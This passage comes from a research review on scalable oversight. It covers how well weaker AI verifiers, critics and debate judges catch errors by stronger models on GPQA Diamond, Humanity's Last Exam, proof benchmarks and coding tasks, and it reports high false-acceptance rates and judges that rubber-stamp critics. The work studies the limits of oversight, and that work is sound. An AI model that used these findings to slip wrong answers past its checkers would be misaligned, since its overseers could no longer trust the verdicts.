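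| Neither | 34 | 55.9% | 58.8% |

All eight samples agreed on a wrong answer 12 times, and the verifier did not accept 8 of those answers. The verifier accepted 13 wrong answers, and the samples disagreed on 9 of them. When the verifier accepted but the samples disagreed, the accepted answer was right only 59% of the time, about the same as when the verifier did not accept and the samples disagreed. Sampling the prover therefore helps a lot even when the verdict is already known.

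Requiring both signals gives 96.3% precision at 54% coverage. In another of the paper's baselines, Sonnet used extended thinking, meaning it could reason at length before answering, and agreement alone reached the same precision at 81% coverage. The dialogues did not use extended thinking, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they do show that a stronger prover can help more than a second signal.

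Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a related system that rewrites an answer as a chain of small steps, each with a stated justification, and certifies it only if model judges pass every step. On 65 GPQA Diamond questions, using frontier models and web search, 97.1% of the certified answers were correct (95% interval 85% to 99.5%).

Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, ran the same system with smaller open-weight models on 100 GPQA Diamond questions, three times each. The solver's first answers were right 56% of the time, while certified answers were right 87.6% of the time, at 35% coverage. With roughly the same amount of generated text, enough for eight samples, self-consistency reached 82.9% precision at the same coverage. The 4.8-point difference has an interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment doesn't show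 which method is better. With 30 samples and about 1.6 times the verifier's total budget, self-consistency reached 92.7% precision at 41% coverage.

Combining different kinds of check also helped in Saldivar and Slivinski's work. On 185 expert questions, the step-by-step system had 91.4% precision, and a judge that read whole answers had 92.4% at the same coverage. The two mostly failed on different questions, and answers that passed both were right 96.1% of the time.

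### Reasoning errors and missing knowledge

Sedoc and colleagues argue that a verifier can catch faulty reasoning without knowing the subject. It can expose a wrong sign or an inconsistent ratio by asking how the second step follows from the first. But if the prover reasons correctly from a false premise, the verifier has to know that the premise is false. This would explain why a weak verifier can be useful on some questions and not on others.

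Their main evidence comes from the GPT pair. In chemistry, where many questions need a long derivation, every answer that GPT-5.4-mini accepted was right, and the gap was 46.2 points. In physics the gap was only 9.9 points. Sedoc and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to subtler errors that require physical knowledge to notice.

The perfect score in chemistry is based on 15 accepted answers out of 93 questions, so the 95% interval for precision extends down to about 80%. Haiku did worse in chemistry. With the stricter prompt, 9 of the 46 Sonnet answers it accepted were wrong.

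The small gap in physics has a simpler explanation. GPT-5.4 ended with the right answer on 82 of 86 physics questions, so even a perfect verifier would have had only four errors to find. GPT-5.4-mini withheld three of them. In chemistry, the prover ended with 36 wrong answers, and the verifier withheld all 36, along with 42 of the 57 right ones. This is good evidence that the verifier is strict in chemistry and can tell some right answers from wrong ones there, but it doesn't show how the verifier does so. The published results don't classify the prover's errors or show how GPT-5.4-mini would have answered the questions alone, so the verifier may simply have accepted the answers it already knew.

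The Gemini pair's results fit the argument a little better. All three wrong answers that Flash-Lite accepted were in biology, where factual knowledge plausibly matters more, but it accepted only 13 biology answers. Haiku's challenge in the retrovirus dialogue also depended on knowing that machines can read RNA directly, which shows how hard it is to separate questioning the logic from knowing the subject.

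Planting errors gives a more direct test. Saldivar and Slivinski generated 95 arguments, each with one known error, and gave them to GPT-5.5 either whole or as separate steps. The model could search the web in both cases.

| Planted error | Caught when reading the whole argument | Caught when checking steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 20 of 32 | 29 of 32 |
| Fabricated citation | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
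| Arithmetic error | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

Arithmetic errors and circular reasoning were easy to catch, as Sedoc and colleagues would expect. Fabricated citations were easy too, probably because the judge could look them up, so missing knowledge matters less when a verifier has a search tool. The judge that read whole arguments had the most trouble with hidden premises, which are reasoning errors. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly reports that every model it tested had the most trouble with omissions, and that detection of them varied when the researchers repeated the same request.

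A verifier can spot a wrong sign by reading the argument, but to notice an omitted condition, such as that a step works only at constant pressure, it has to know that the condition matters. Some reasoning errors therefore require as much subject knowledge to catch as false facts do. Splitting the argument into steps helps because each step must state what it relies on. With the argument split this way, GPT-5.5 caught 91% of hidden premises, up from 63%.

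A right answer can come with a flawed argument. Gupta and colleagues gave their 105 certified arguments to an outside model that did not have the answer key, and it rejected 25 whose answers were right. No human experts checked these rejections, so the outside model may have made some of them by mistake or because the version it read lacked context. But the 87.6% precision measures only how often the accepted answers match the key, so someone who plans to reuse an argument needs a separate check of its steps.

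## What happens on benchmarks that are too hard for the verifier?

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert-level questions in fields from medicine and mathematics to the humanities. Sedoc and colleagues ran their protocol on 513 of its multiple-choice questions with three pairs of models. For one pair, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, 93.5% of the answers that Haiku accepted unchanged were right on GPQA Diamond, but only 15.2% were right on HLE.

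The table compares this pair with a stronger one, using the counts in Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis. "The rest" means every answer that the verifier did not accept unchanged.

| 513 HLE questions | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answers that were right | 96 (18.7%) | 215 (41.9%) |
| Right answers accepted | 24 of 96 (25.0%) | 158 of 215 (73.5%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 134 of 417 (32.1%) | 110 of 298 (36.9%) |
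| Precision | 15.2% of 158 | 59.0% of 268 |
| Accuracy on the rest, after the dialogue | 22.3% of 355 | 31.0% of 245 |
| Accuracy on the rest, before the dialogue | 20.3% of 355 | 23.3% of 245 |
| Acceptance gap in points (95% interval) | −7.1 (−13.9 to +0.1) | +27.9 (+19.6 to +36.3) |

These models date from late 2025 and the first half of 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The results are best read as an example of what happens when questions are too hard for the verifier, not as a measure of current models' ability on HLE.

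### Haiku's verdicts carried no useful signal

Haiku accepted a smaller share of Sonnet's right answers than of its wrong ones. Of the answers Haiku accepted, 15.2% were right, compared with 18.7% of all initial answers.

The data suggest but don't establish that answers Haiku rejected were more likely to be right than answers it accepted. The interval for the gap just includes zero, and part of the gap comes from answers that Sonnet corrected during the dialogue. Of the 355 answers in the rest, 72 were right before the dialogue and 79 after it. Scoring the initial answers instead shrinks the gap to −5.1 points, with an interval of roughly −12 to +2.

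The evidence that the verifier's acceptance is not a useful signal on HLE is much stronger. Acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by 0.78 (95% interval about 0.54 to 1.13), compared with about 4.5 for the same verifier on GPQA Diamond. Even at the top of the HLE interval, acceptance would raise odds of 1 to 4 only to 1.13 to 4.

All of these figures rest on the assumption that HLE's answer key is correct. Any mistakes in the key that are equally common among accepted answers and the rest would shrink the measured gap but couldn't change its sign. Mistakes concentrated among the accepted answers could have a larger effect. For example, if Sonnet was actually right on 12 of the 134 accepted answers that the key marks as wrong, precision would be 22.8% and the gap would disappear.

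The number of options per question matters for judging Sonnet but not Haiku, because a verifier that decides at random has an expected gap of zero however many options there are. Sedoc and colleagues' prover prompt offers four letters, A to D, but the paper does not give the number of options in the HLE questions. Guessing among four would be right 25% of the time, more often than Sonnet was. So either many of the questions have more options, or Sonnet's partial knowledge led it to wrong ones. If the experimenters used the same prompt on questions with a fifth option, Sonnet could not have chosen it.

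### Harder questions and worse checking

Precision can fall because the prover is right less often or because the verifier checks less well. We can separate the two causes by applying Haiku's acceptance rates from GPQA Diamond to HLE. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted 101 of 151 right answers and 7 of 47 wrong ones. At those rates, it would have accepted about 64 of the 96 right answers and 62 of the 417 wrong ones on HLE.

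| Case | Odds that an accepted answer is right | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, as measured | 14.4 to 1 | 93.5% |
| HLE answers, GPQA acceptance rates | 1.03 to 1 | 51% |
| HLE, as measured | 0.18 to 1 | 15% |

The fall from 93.5% to 51% would have happened even if Haiku had checked as well as before, because the questions were harder and Sonnet was wrong far more often. The further fall from 51% to 15% happened because Haiku checked less well.

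The middle figure is uncertain because Haiku had only 47 wrong answers to judge on GPQA Diamond. The 95% interval for its false-acceptance rate there, about 7% to 28%, means the middle figure could be anywhere from 36% to 68%. Even 36% is well above 15%, so the checking did get worse.

The number of percentage points attributed to each cause depends on which change is considered first. If Haiku's checking had worsened first, on questions as easy for Sonnet as GPQA Diamond, precision would have dropped from 93.5% to 71%, and the harder questions would account for the rest of the fall. In either order, harder questions divided the odds by about 14 and worse checking by about 6.

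A stronger prover could restore much of the precision lost on harder questions without any change to the verifier, but the verdicts still wouldn't be useful. If the prover were right 90% of the time and Haiku's acceptance rates were the same as on HLE, about 87.5% of the accepted answers would be correct, so it would be better to skip the verifier and accept every answer.

### Did Haiku accept what it could not judge?

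Sedoc and colleagues argue that the gap was negative because Haiku could construct a challenge only where it had some knowledge of the subject, which it lacked on the hard questions. On their account, it therefore challenged claims it partly recognised and accepted claims it could not evaluate. In their later paper, Zhang and colleagues call this only one possible explanation.

The idea is plausible given the protocol's standard verifier prompt. Under it, the verifier should accept an argument that is logically sound and internally consistent, and should avoid unnecessary challenges because rounds are limited. A verifier that knows nothing about a topic may find a wrong argument consistent. The direction of the gap also fits, since the answers in the rest were right slightly more often to begin with, as one would expect if they included the questions both models knew something about.

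However, Haiku accepted only 31% of answers unchanged on HLE, compared with 54.5% on GPQA Diamond. If it usually accepted what it could not judge, it should have accepted a larger share on HLE, the harder benchmark. The explanation holds only if Haiku partly recognised most of HLE, or if it also challenged many unfamiliar claims.

Differences between subjects could also produce a negative gap, even if Haiku doesn't favour wrong answers within any subject. Suppose Sonnet gets 30 of 100 questions right in one subject and 10 of 100 in another, and Haiku accepts 20% of the answers in the first and 40% in the second, regardless of whether they are right. Across both subjects, 10 of the 60 accepted answers are right (17%), against 30 of the 140 rejected answers (21%), a gap of about −5 points.

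Results by subject for Sonnet and Haiku would test this, but Sedoc and colleagues give a breakdown only for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Haiku's own answers to the 513 questions would also help. If the half-recognition explanation is right, Haiku working alone should do better on the questions where it raised a challenge than where it accepted straight away. Zhang and colleagues add that an explanation requires records of which challenges the verifier chose, what evidence the prover supplied and which checks the verifier ran.

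### A stronger pair kept the signal but not the precision

With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, acceptance roughly doubled the odds that an answer was right. Gemini accepted a larger share of wrong answers than Haiku did (37% versus 32%), but its verdicts were informative because it also accepted 73.5% of right answers, compared with Haiku's 25%. The false-acceptance rate alone therefore isn't enough to judge a verifier.

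The prover accounts for part of this pair's higher precision. If Haiku's HLE acceptance rates had applied to GPT-5.5's initial answers, precision would have been about 36%. That is higher than the 15% with Sonnet's answers but still below GPT-5.5's accuracy of 42%. Gemini's better checking accounts for the rest of the rise, from 36% to 59%.

A precision of 59% is too low for a "high-confidence" label, since 110 of the 268 accepted answers were wrong. For precision to reach 90% at these acceptance rates, GPT-5.5 would have needed to answer about 82% of the questions correctly before the dialogue. The verdicts could still help decide which questions to send to an expert first, because only 31% of the answers that weren't accepted were right.

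The dialogues also improved GPT-5.5's answers, from 215 right to 234, whereas on GPQA Diamond the challenges had not improved the answers overall. All the corrections fall in the rest, so they make the verdicts look worse. The gap is +35.7 points when scored on the initial answers.

Sedoc and colleagues break down this pair's results by subject. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Subject | Questions | Accepted answers right | The rest right | Gap in points |
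|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 147 | 34 of 68 | 26 of 79 | +17.1 |
| Mathematics | 89 | 46 of 60 | 8 of 29 | +49.1 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 79 | 26 of 42 | 14 of 37 | +24.1 |
| Computer science and AI | 66 | 24 of 35 | 10 of 31 | +36.3 |
| Other | 44 | 9 of 17 | 5 of 27 | +34.4 |
| Physics | 37 | 7 of 21 | 3 of 16 | +14.6 |
| Chemistry | 26 | 7 of 9 | 5 of 17 | +48.4 |
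| Engineering | 25 | 5 of 16 | 5 of 9 | −24.3 |

With only 25 questions, the engineering results are weak evidence that Gemini's verdicts were badly inverted in that subject. If acceptance had nothing to do with correctness, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 40% of the time. If three of the nine engineering answers Gemini did not accept had been right, instead of five, the gap would have been −2 points. We should expect an odd result in the smallest of eight subjects. Chemistry's gap of +48.4 points is also uncertain because it depends on only nine accepted answers, far fewer than the 60 that make the similar gap in mathematics much more secure.

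The remaining pair, with Opus 4.6 as the prover and Sonnet 4.6 as the verifier, falls in between. Sedoc and colleagues report 41.4% precision at 67% coverage and a gap of +4.3 points. With 513 questions, the interval for such a gap runs from about −5 to +13, so the gap is compatible with no signal. Zhang and colleagues could not recompute the gap because the run records for this pair omit answer changes, so nobody can confirm which accepted answers the prover had left unchanged.

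### How difficulty and prover strength affect checking

GPQA Diamond and HLE differ in subjects and question style as well as difficulty. *Variation in Verification* isolates difficulty better. It measured how often 15 models solved each problem, sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, and had the same models judge one another's solutions. As problems got harder, verifiers accepted a smaller share of correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they accepted showed no clear trend.

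Haiku's results fit only half of this pattern. Its true-acceptance rate fell from 67% on GPQA Diamond to 25% on HLE, but its false-acceptance rate also rose, from 15% to 32%, so difficulty alone may not explain why it did so badly. Unfamiliar subject matter may have contributed. The pattern may also not hold for newer models, since *Variation in Verification* tested GPT-4o and open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

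The study also shows that stronger models' errors are harder to catch, and that this can matter a lot. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B, the difference in accuracy between them shrank by 75.7%, because GPT-4o could remove more of the smaller model's mistakes. A better prover therefore raises precision by being right more often, but its errors are harder to spot, which offsets some of the gain.

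The verifier's own problem-solving ability mattered most on problems of medium difficulty, where better solvers were steadily better verifiers. On the hardest problems, the study describes the relationship as limited by a threshold, and in some cases GPT-4o was no more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. If newer models behave the same way, replacing Haiku with a slightly better verifier might have helped little on HLE. The small gap for Opus and Sonnet is consistent with this, though that pair also had a different prover.

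### Checking whole proofs

A verifier has to judge a mathematical proof by its argument, because there is no answer letter to match as there is in a multiple-choice question. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts with PhD-level training mark 888 proofs written by language models, at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams, and then asked other models whether each proof was valid.

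The figures in the table's last column come from applying each model's acceptance rates to a set in which half of the proofs are valid. The proving score is the average score that an automatic verifier trained by the researchers gave to the model's own proofs of doctoral-level problems.

| Verifier | Doctoral-level proving score | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Precision if half are valid |
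|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 48.9 | 78.9% | 26.7% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.0 | 78.1% | 29.4% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.8 | 94.0% | 51.0% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.2 | 95.2% | 61.3% | 61% |

Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss-120b performed almost identically as verifiers, although Opus could prove 40% of the doctoral-level problems and gpt-oss-120b about 2%. Both accepted more than 95% of the valid proofs, but also more than 60% of the invalid ones. Being able to write proofs is evidently not enough for a model to check them reliably.

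These false-acceptance rates are higher than one should expect on ordinary proofs. Kong and colleagues built the set by running a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, several times on each proof and keeping only the proofs on which its verdicts varied, which excluded those that were trivial to judge. The rates therefore apply to plausible proofs with errors that are easy to miss, which are the ones users most need help with.

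Some of the correct rejections were partly luck. When the researchers counted a rejection only if its stated reasons agreed with the experts' notes, GPT-5.5's rate of rejecting invalid proofs fell from 73% to 55%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with wrong or incomplete reasons. Those verdicts are still right, but a verifier that objects to a harmless step and misses the fatal one could easily accept the proof once the prover has revised the harmless step.

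As a verifier, GPT-5.5 also missed kinds of errors that it rarely made as a prover. Structural faults, such as an incomplete argument or a reference to the wrong earlier step, accounted for 2 of its 94 failures as a prover, but for 25 of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted in the error analysis. It also rejected 95 valid proofs. According to the experts' annotations, it was too strict in 94 of these cases, treating conventional omissions or unusual notation as real errors.

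On 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both the proving and the checking tests, models that were better at proving were also better at rejecting invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78). They also tended to accept fewer valid proofs (−0.49), and proving ability was only weakly related to the score that combines the two (0.21). With only 11 models tested, 0.78 is the only one of these correlations that is clearly more than chance. A strong prover is thus a reasonable verifier if false acceptance is the main worry, but it may reject many valid proofs.

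Kong and colleagues also trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on expert annotations, then accepted a proof only if the model accepted it in all eight separate passes. On 94 proofs held out from training, this verifier accepted 79% of valid proofs and 15% of invalid ones. Before training, the model accepted 76% of valid proofs and 48% of invalid ones. GPT-5.5 accepted 63% and 20%. The test is small, and the researchers claim only that the verifier generalises to new proofs, not to new areas of mathematics.

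Repeated passes help little when a verifier keeps making the same mistake. A single pass of the trained verifier accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and 23% of invalid ones. Requiring all eight passes to accept lowered those rates only to 79.4% and 15%. If the passes had been independent, with the same rates for every proof, the requirement would have cut true acceptance to 19% and false acceptance to about one in 100,000. Most proofs that get past the verifier once get past it every time, whether they are valid or not. The requirement is still worthwhile, since it removed about a third of the false acceptances and lowered true acceptance by only two points.

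### Low calibration error where almost nothing passes

On research-level problems, a different statistic can make a confidence signal look better than it is. In *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to prove 398 theorems from 138 papers accepted at two theoretical computer science conferences in 2026. A proof was accepted if at least two of three GPT-5.5 runs approved it. In separate runs, the prover also stated its confidence in its proof.

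| Prover | Proofs accepted | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, three effort settings | 1.8% to 2.3% | 1.7% to 2.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, second-highest effort | 15.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest effort | 18.1% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 10.8% | 19.1% |

Yang and colleagues compute the calibration error by grouping proofs by stated confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its proofs that were accepted, and taking the root mean square of the differences, weighted by group size. Opus 4.8 has by far the lowest error. But a model that gave 2% confidence to each of its 398 proofs, about eight of which passed, would have an error close to zero even though its confidence couldn't be used to tell those eight from the rest.

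A high error doesn't rule out good discrimination either, so we can't tell from the table which prover best recognises its own good proofs. Yang and colleagues make the same point about Opus and say that a proper assessment would need expert labels and other measures.

The target is also only a proxy, because these confidences are compared with GPT-5.5's votes and not with the truth. One of the researchers read ten accepted proofs by GPT-5.5 and found all of them correct. This is encouraging, but precision could still be as low as about 70%, and the check doesn't measure how many valid proofs were rejected.

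When a prover almost never succeeds, precision is uncertain even with a very strict verifier. In the main comparison, the vote accepted 3 of the 398 proofs that Opus 4.8 wrote at its highest effort in a single attempt. If nearly all 398 were invalid, the false-acceptance rate was below 1% whether the three accepted proofs were all valid or all invalid.

The vote was much stricter here than GPT-5.5 was on Kong and colleagues' proofs. If 2% of a prover's proofs were valid and the verifier accepted 79% of valid proofs and 27% of invalid ones, it would accept more than a quarter of all the proofs, and only about 6% of those it accepted would be valid.

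Opus 4.8's behavior as a verifier varied even more between studies. When Yang and colleagues had it judge the same proofs as the vote, it accepted at least one of GPT-5.6 Sol's five proofs for 93 of the 398 theorems, compared with 94 for the vote. On Kong and colleagues' set, it accepted 62% of invalid proofs. At that rate, it would have accepted at least one proof for most of the 398 theorems. The verifier's instructions differed between the two studies, and Kong and colleagues had picked proofs that were hard to judge. A false-acceptance rate measured on one set of proofs can therefore be badly wrong for another, even when the same model is the verifier.

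## Does a critic make a weak judge's verdict more reliable?

A judge who cannot find the error in an argument may still recognise it once another model points it out. Debate relies on this, but it has helped in only some experimental settings.

In Khan and colleagues' study, the judges were weak because they had not read the story. The debaters could quote passages from it, and the judges could tell which quotes were genuine. After a debate, model judges picked the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. These judges lacked information more than ability, and the quotes supplied some of that information.

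In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. But in six of the tasks, including mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and on those, weaker judges did little or no better after a debate than when they answered alone.

The open versions of these protocols, in which a model chooses which answer to defend, gave an early sign that an opponent helps. A consultant arguing alone was equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so the judge's acceptance carried no information about correctness ($t = f$). When another model argued against the chosen answer, the judge accepted slightly fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones.

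In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results on coding and reasoning tasks. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges did as well or better when they saw the debaters' answers without the arguments.

Faulty tests explain part of this. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, against 30% when they saw only the answer. A later review, mostly by language models, flagged problems in 646 of the tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but its test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them, but the benchmark counted them as wrong.

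### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, changed both the tasks and the format. A prover, which they call the proposer, writes an answer. A critic, which is a second copy of the same model, then states whether it agrees and why. A weaker model from the same family judges whether the answer is right. In earlier open debates the opponent always had to disagree, but here the critic can endorse the answer.

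The experiments compare four formats, with the same initial answer in nearly all of them:

- Answer alone: the judge sees only the prover's answer.
- Consultancy: the prover also argues for its answer over several turns.
- Single critique: the judge sees the answer and the critic's opening statement.
- Full debate: the prover and critic also exchange rebuttals.

The tasks have answers that can be checked automatically. CodeContests+ consists of competitive programming problems, and a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. In ARC-AGI-2, a solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

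Elasky and colleagues score the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it handles right answers and wrong ones. Let $A$ be the number of right answers it accepts, $B$ the number of wrong answers it rejects, and $E$ the number of mistakes of either kind. Then

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2A}{2A+E} + \frac{2B}{2B+E}\right).$$

Suppose 60.8% of the answers are right and the judge accepts all of them. The judge's accuracy is then 60.8%, but $B$ is zero and its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

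The table compares consultancy with full debate. Its last three columns are calculated from the published error rates and are approximate, particularly for the Gemini and smaller Qwen pairings, because those consultancy runs did not use exactly the same answers or questions as the debates.

| Prover and critic, judge | Task | Macro-F1 | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Precision |
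|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.77 → 0.91 | 49% → 22% | 99% → 100% | 77% → 88% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 → 0.77 | 70% → 47% | 96% → 99% | 68% → 76% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.69 → 0.83 | 61% → 33% | 95% → 95% | 81% → 89% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.78 → 0.79 | 42% → 42% | 93% → 95% | 82% → 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.74 → 0.74 | 38% → 43% | 84% → 88% | 80% → 79% |

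Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings, and the 95% intervals all exclude zero. It had no measurable effect in the other two, where the intervals rule out gains of more than about four points. Debate helped mainly by leading the judge to reject wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted.

These are improvements from a poor starting point. After a full debate, Opus 4.5 still accepted almost half of the wrong answers, and about a quarter of the answers it accepted were wrong.

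The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the prover's defence and work through an example itself. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing's gain fell from 14 points to 7, because the judge did better in consultancies and about as well as before in debates. The simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse in every format, partly because it more often produced verdicts the software could not read.

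### When did the critic help?

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to make a weak judge's verdict more reliable. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. The judge must also check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them.

The evidence for the first condition is fairly direct. All figures in this table are macro-F1, and those in the critic's column are calculated from how often the critic agreed with right and wrong answers.

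| Prover and critic, judge | Judge, answer alone | Critic's own verdict | Judge, after a single critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In the three pairings that gained, the critic was 12 to 19 points better than the judge. In the smaller Qwen pairing they were about equal, and gpt-oss-120B was worse as a critic than the much smaller gpt-oss-20B was as a judge, endorsing more than half of the wrong programs. One possible reason is that the critic was a copy of the model that wrote the programs, so it may have repeated the same mistakes. The judge was also prompted to be more sceptical than the critic was.

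A judge's own ability to solve the tasks was a poor predictor of whether it would gain from a critic. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of its puzzles and gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming problems and gained nothing. The tasks differ, so the two solving rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a judge that could not have found a puzzle's rule can plausibly test a proposed rule against the examples.

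A critic's benefit depends on whether it checks answers better than the particular judge it is paired with. Being better at checking answers than at producing them also didn't predict which pairings would gain, because the same model showed this advantage in every pairing, including those that gained nothing.

For the condition about checking, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts and label whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. The rates below cover only correct verdicts.

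| Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Single critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

No human has checked these labels, and each rate has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 13 points. But the rates for gpt-oss-20B fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, a drop far too large for sampling error to explain.

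In one programming problem, a critic's objection led the judge to a useful check. The task was to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The prover's program rejected an input only if $s$ was smaller than $n$ or above the maximum possible sum. When the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, saw only the answer, it traced the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. When a critic was added, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is $2n-1$. The judge then tried $n = 3$ and $s = 3$, which neither debater had traced, found that the program built a tree with a sum of 5, and correctly rejected the program.

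In another problem, gpt-oss-120B's program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the correct output is 1. The critic pointed out this input but misstated the program's output. The gpt-oss-20B judge replied with a table of test cases, in which it wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program.

These examples can't show whether checking matters separately from having a better critic, because both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two. When gpt-oss-20B stopped checking, its macro-F1 barely changed, but it also had little to gain from a critic worse than itself. Testing the effect of checking would require a pairing where the critic is clearly better but the judge doesn't check.

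### Rubber-stamping

A judge could benefit from a better critic by copying its verdict without checking anything. The three judges that gained ended up within about three points of their critics, which is what copying would produce.

If these judges were checking effectively, they should also notice when the critic is wrong. Elasky and colleagues compared judges' recall when the critic was right with their recall when it was wrong. Recall is the share of cases of a given kind that a judge gets right.

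| Prover and critic, judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.78 | 0.52 |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of debate's benefit comes from the critic's better classification and that the judge is probably just "rubber stamping" it, even though the prompt tells the judge to verify the answer independently. The judge's accuracy drops when the critic is wrong, but this is partly because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, where the judge would do worse anyway. The judge and critic also belong to the same model family and may share blind spots. A commenter on the post suggested pairing models from different families, and Elasky and colleagues agreed to test this.

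Rubber-stamping is hard to reconcile with the finding that Qwen3.5-35B did its own checking in at least 97% of its correct verdicts with a critic. The two may be compatible if the judge traces the program using the inputs the critic chose and looks for the bug the critic described. This would help when the critic is right but give little protection when it is wrong. False acceptances on the puzzles fit this explanation. In at least 89% of them, the judge accepted the prover's rule and checked only that the answer followed it, without properly testing the rule against the puzzle.

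Replacing Qwen3.5-35B with the stronger Qwen3.5-122B as judge of the same transcripts raised macro-F1 from 0.66 to 0.80 when the judge saw only the answer. After a single critique, macro-F1 was 0.85 with either judge, so the judge's own ability hardly mattered once there was a critic. The stronger judge also reduced the gain from full debate over consultancy from 14 points to 3. When the simpler prompt was used as well, the gain was no longer clearly different from zero.

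When a critic agrees with an answer and the judge then accepts it, the two verdicts are closer to one opinion than to two, and their value as a confidence signal depends mostly on the critic's error rates. The critic can also do harm by inventing objections. This was rare on the puzzles, at less than 2% of all answers, but on code, critics wrongly rejected correct programs in 3% to 11% of all cases. In one case, the critic skipped a line that updated a counter while tracing the program by hand, and it repeated the mistake after the prover pointed it out. A judge that cannot run the program may well believe such a trace.

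A critic can also make the judge more lenient. When it saw only the answer, Opus 4.5 accepted 65% of right puzzle answers and 40% of wrong ones. After one critique, it accepted 99% and 49%. Acceptance became somewhat more informative, because $t/f$ rose from 1.6 to 2.0, but a user who mainly wanted to avoid wrong answers would have been better off without the critic.

### Mathematics and the value of more argument

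In June, Elasky and colleagues added three sets of competition mathematics problems. All figures are macro-F1.

| Prover and critic, judge | Answer alone | Single critique | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

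Debate clearly beat consultancy in the first two pairings, so gpt-oss gained on mathematics although it had not gained on code. But the gpt-oss judge did just as well with the answer alone. The prover's defense of its answer had made the judge worse, and debate only brought it back to its answer-only level. The smallest judge did five points worse with full debate than with the answer alone.

Across code, puzzles and mathematics, debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of task and pairing. Adding a single critique to the answer alone improved results by more than three points in only four of the eight. The second comparison is more useful for deciding whether to use a critic, because a judge can assess an answer without hearing the prover argue for it.

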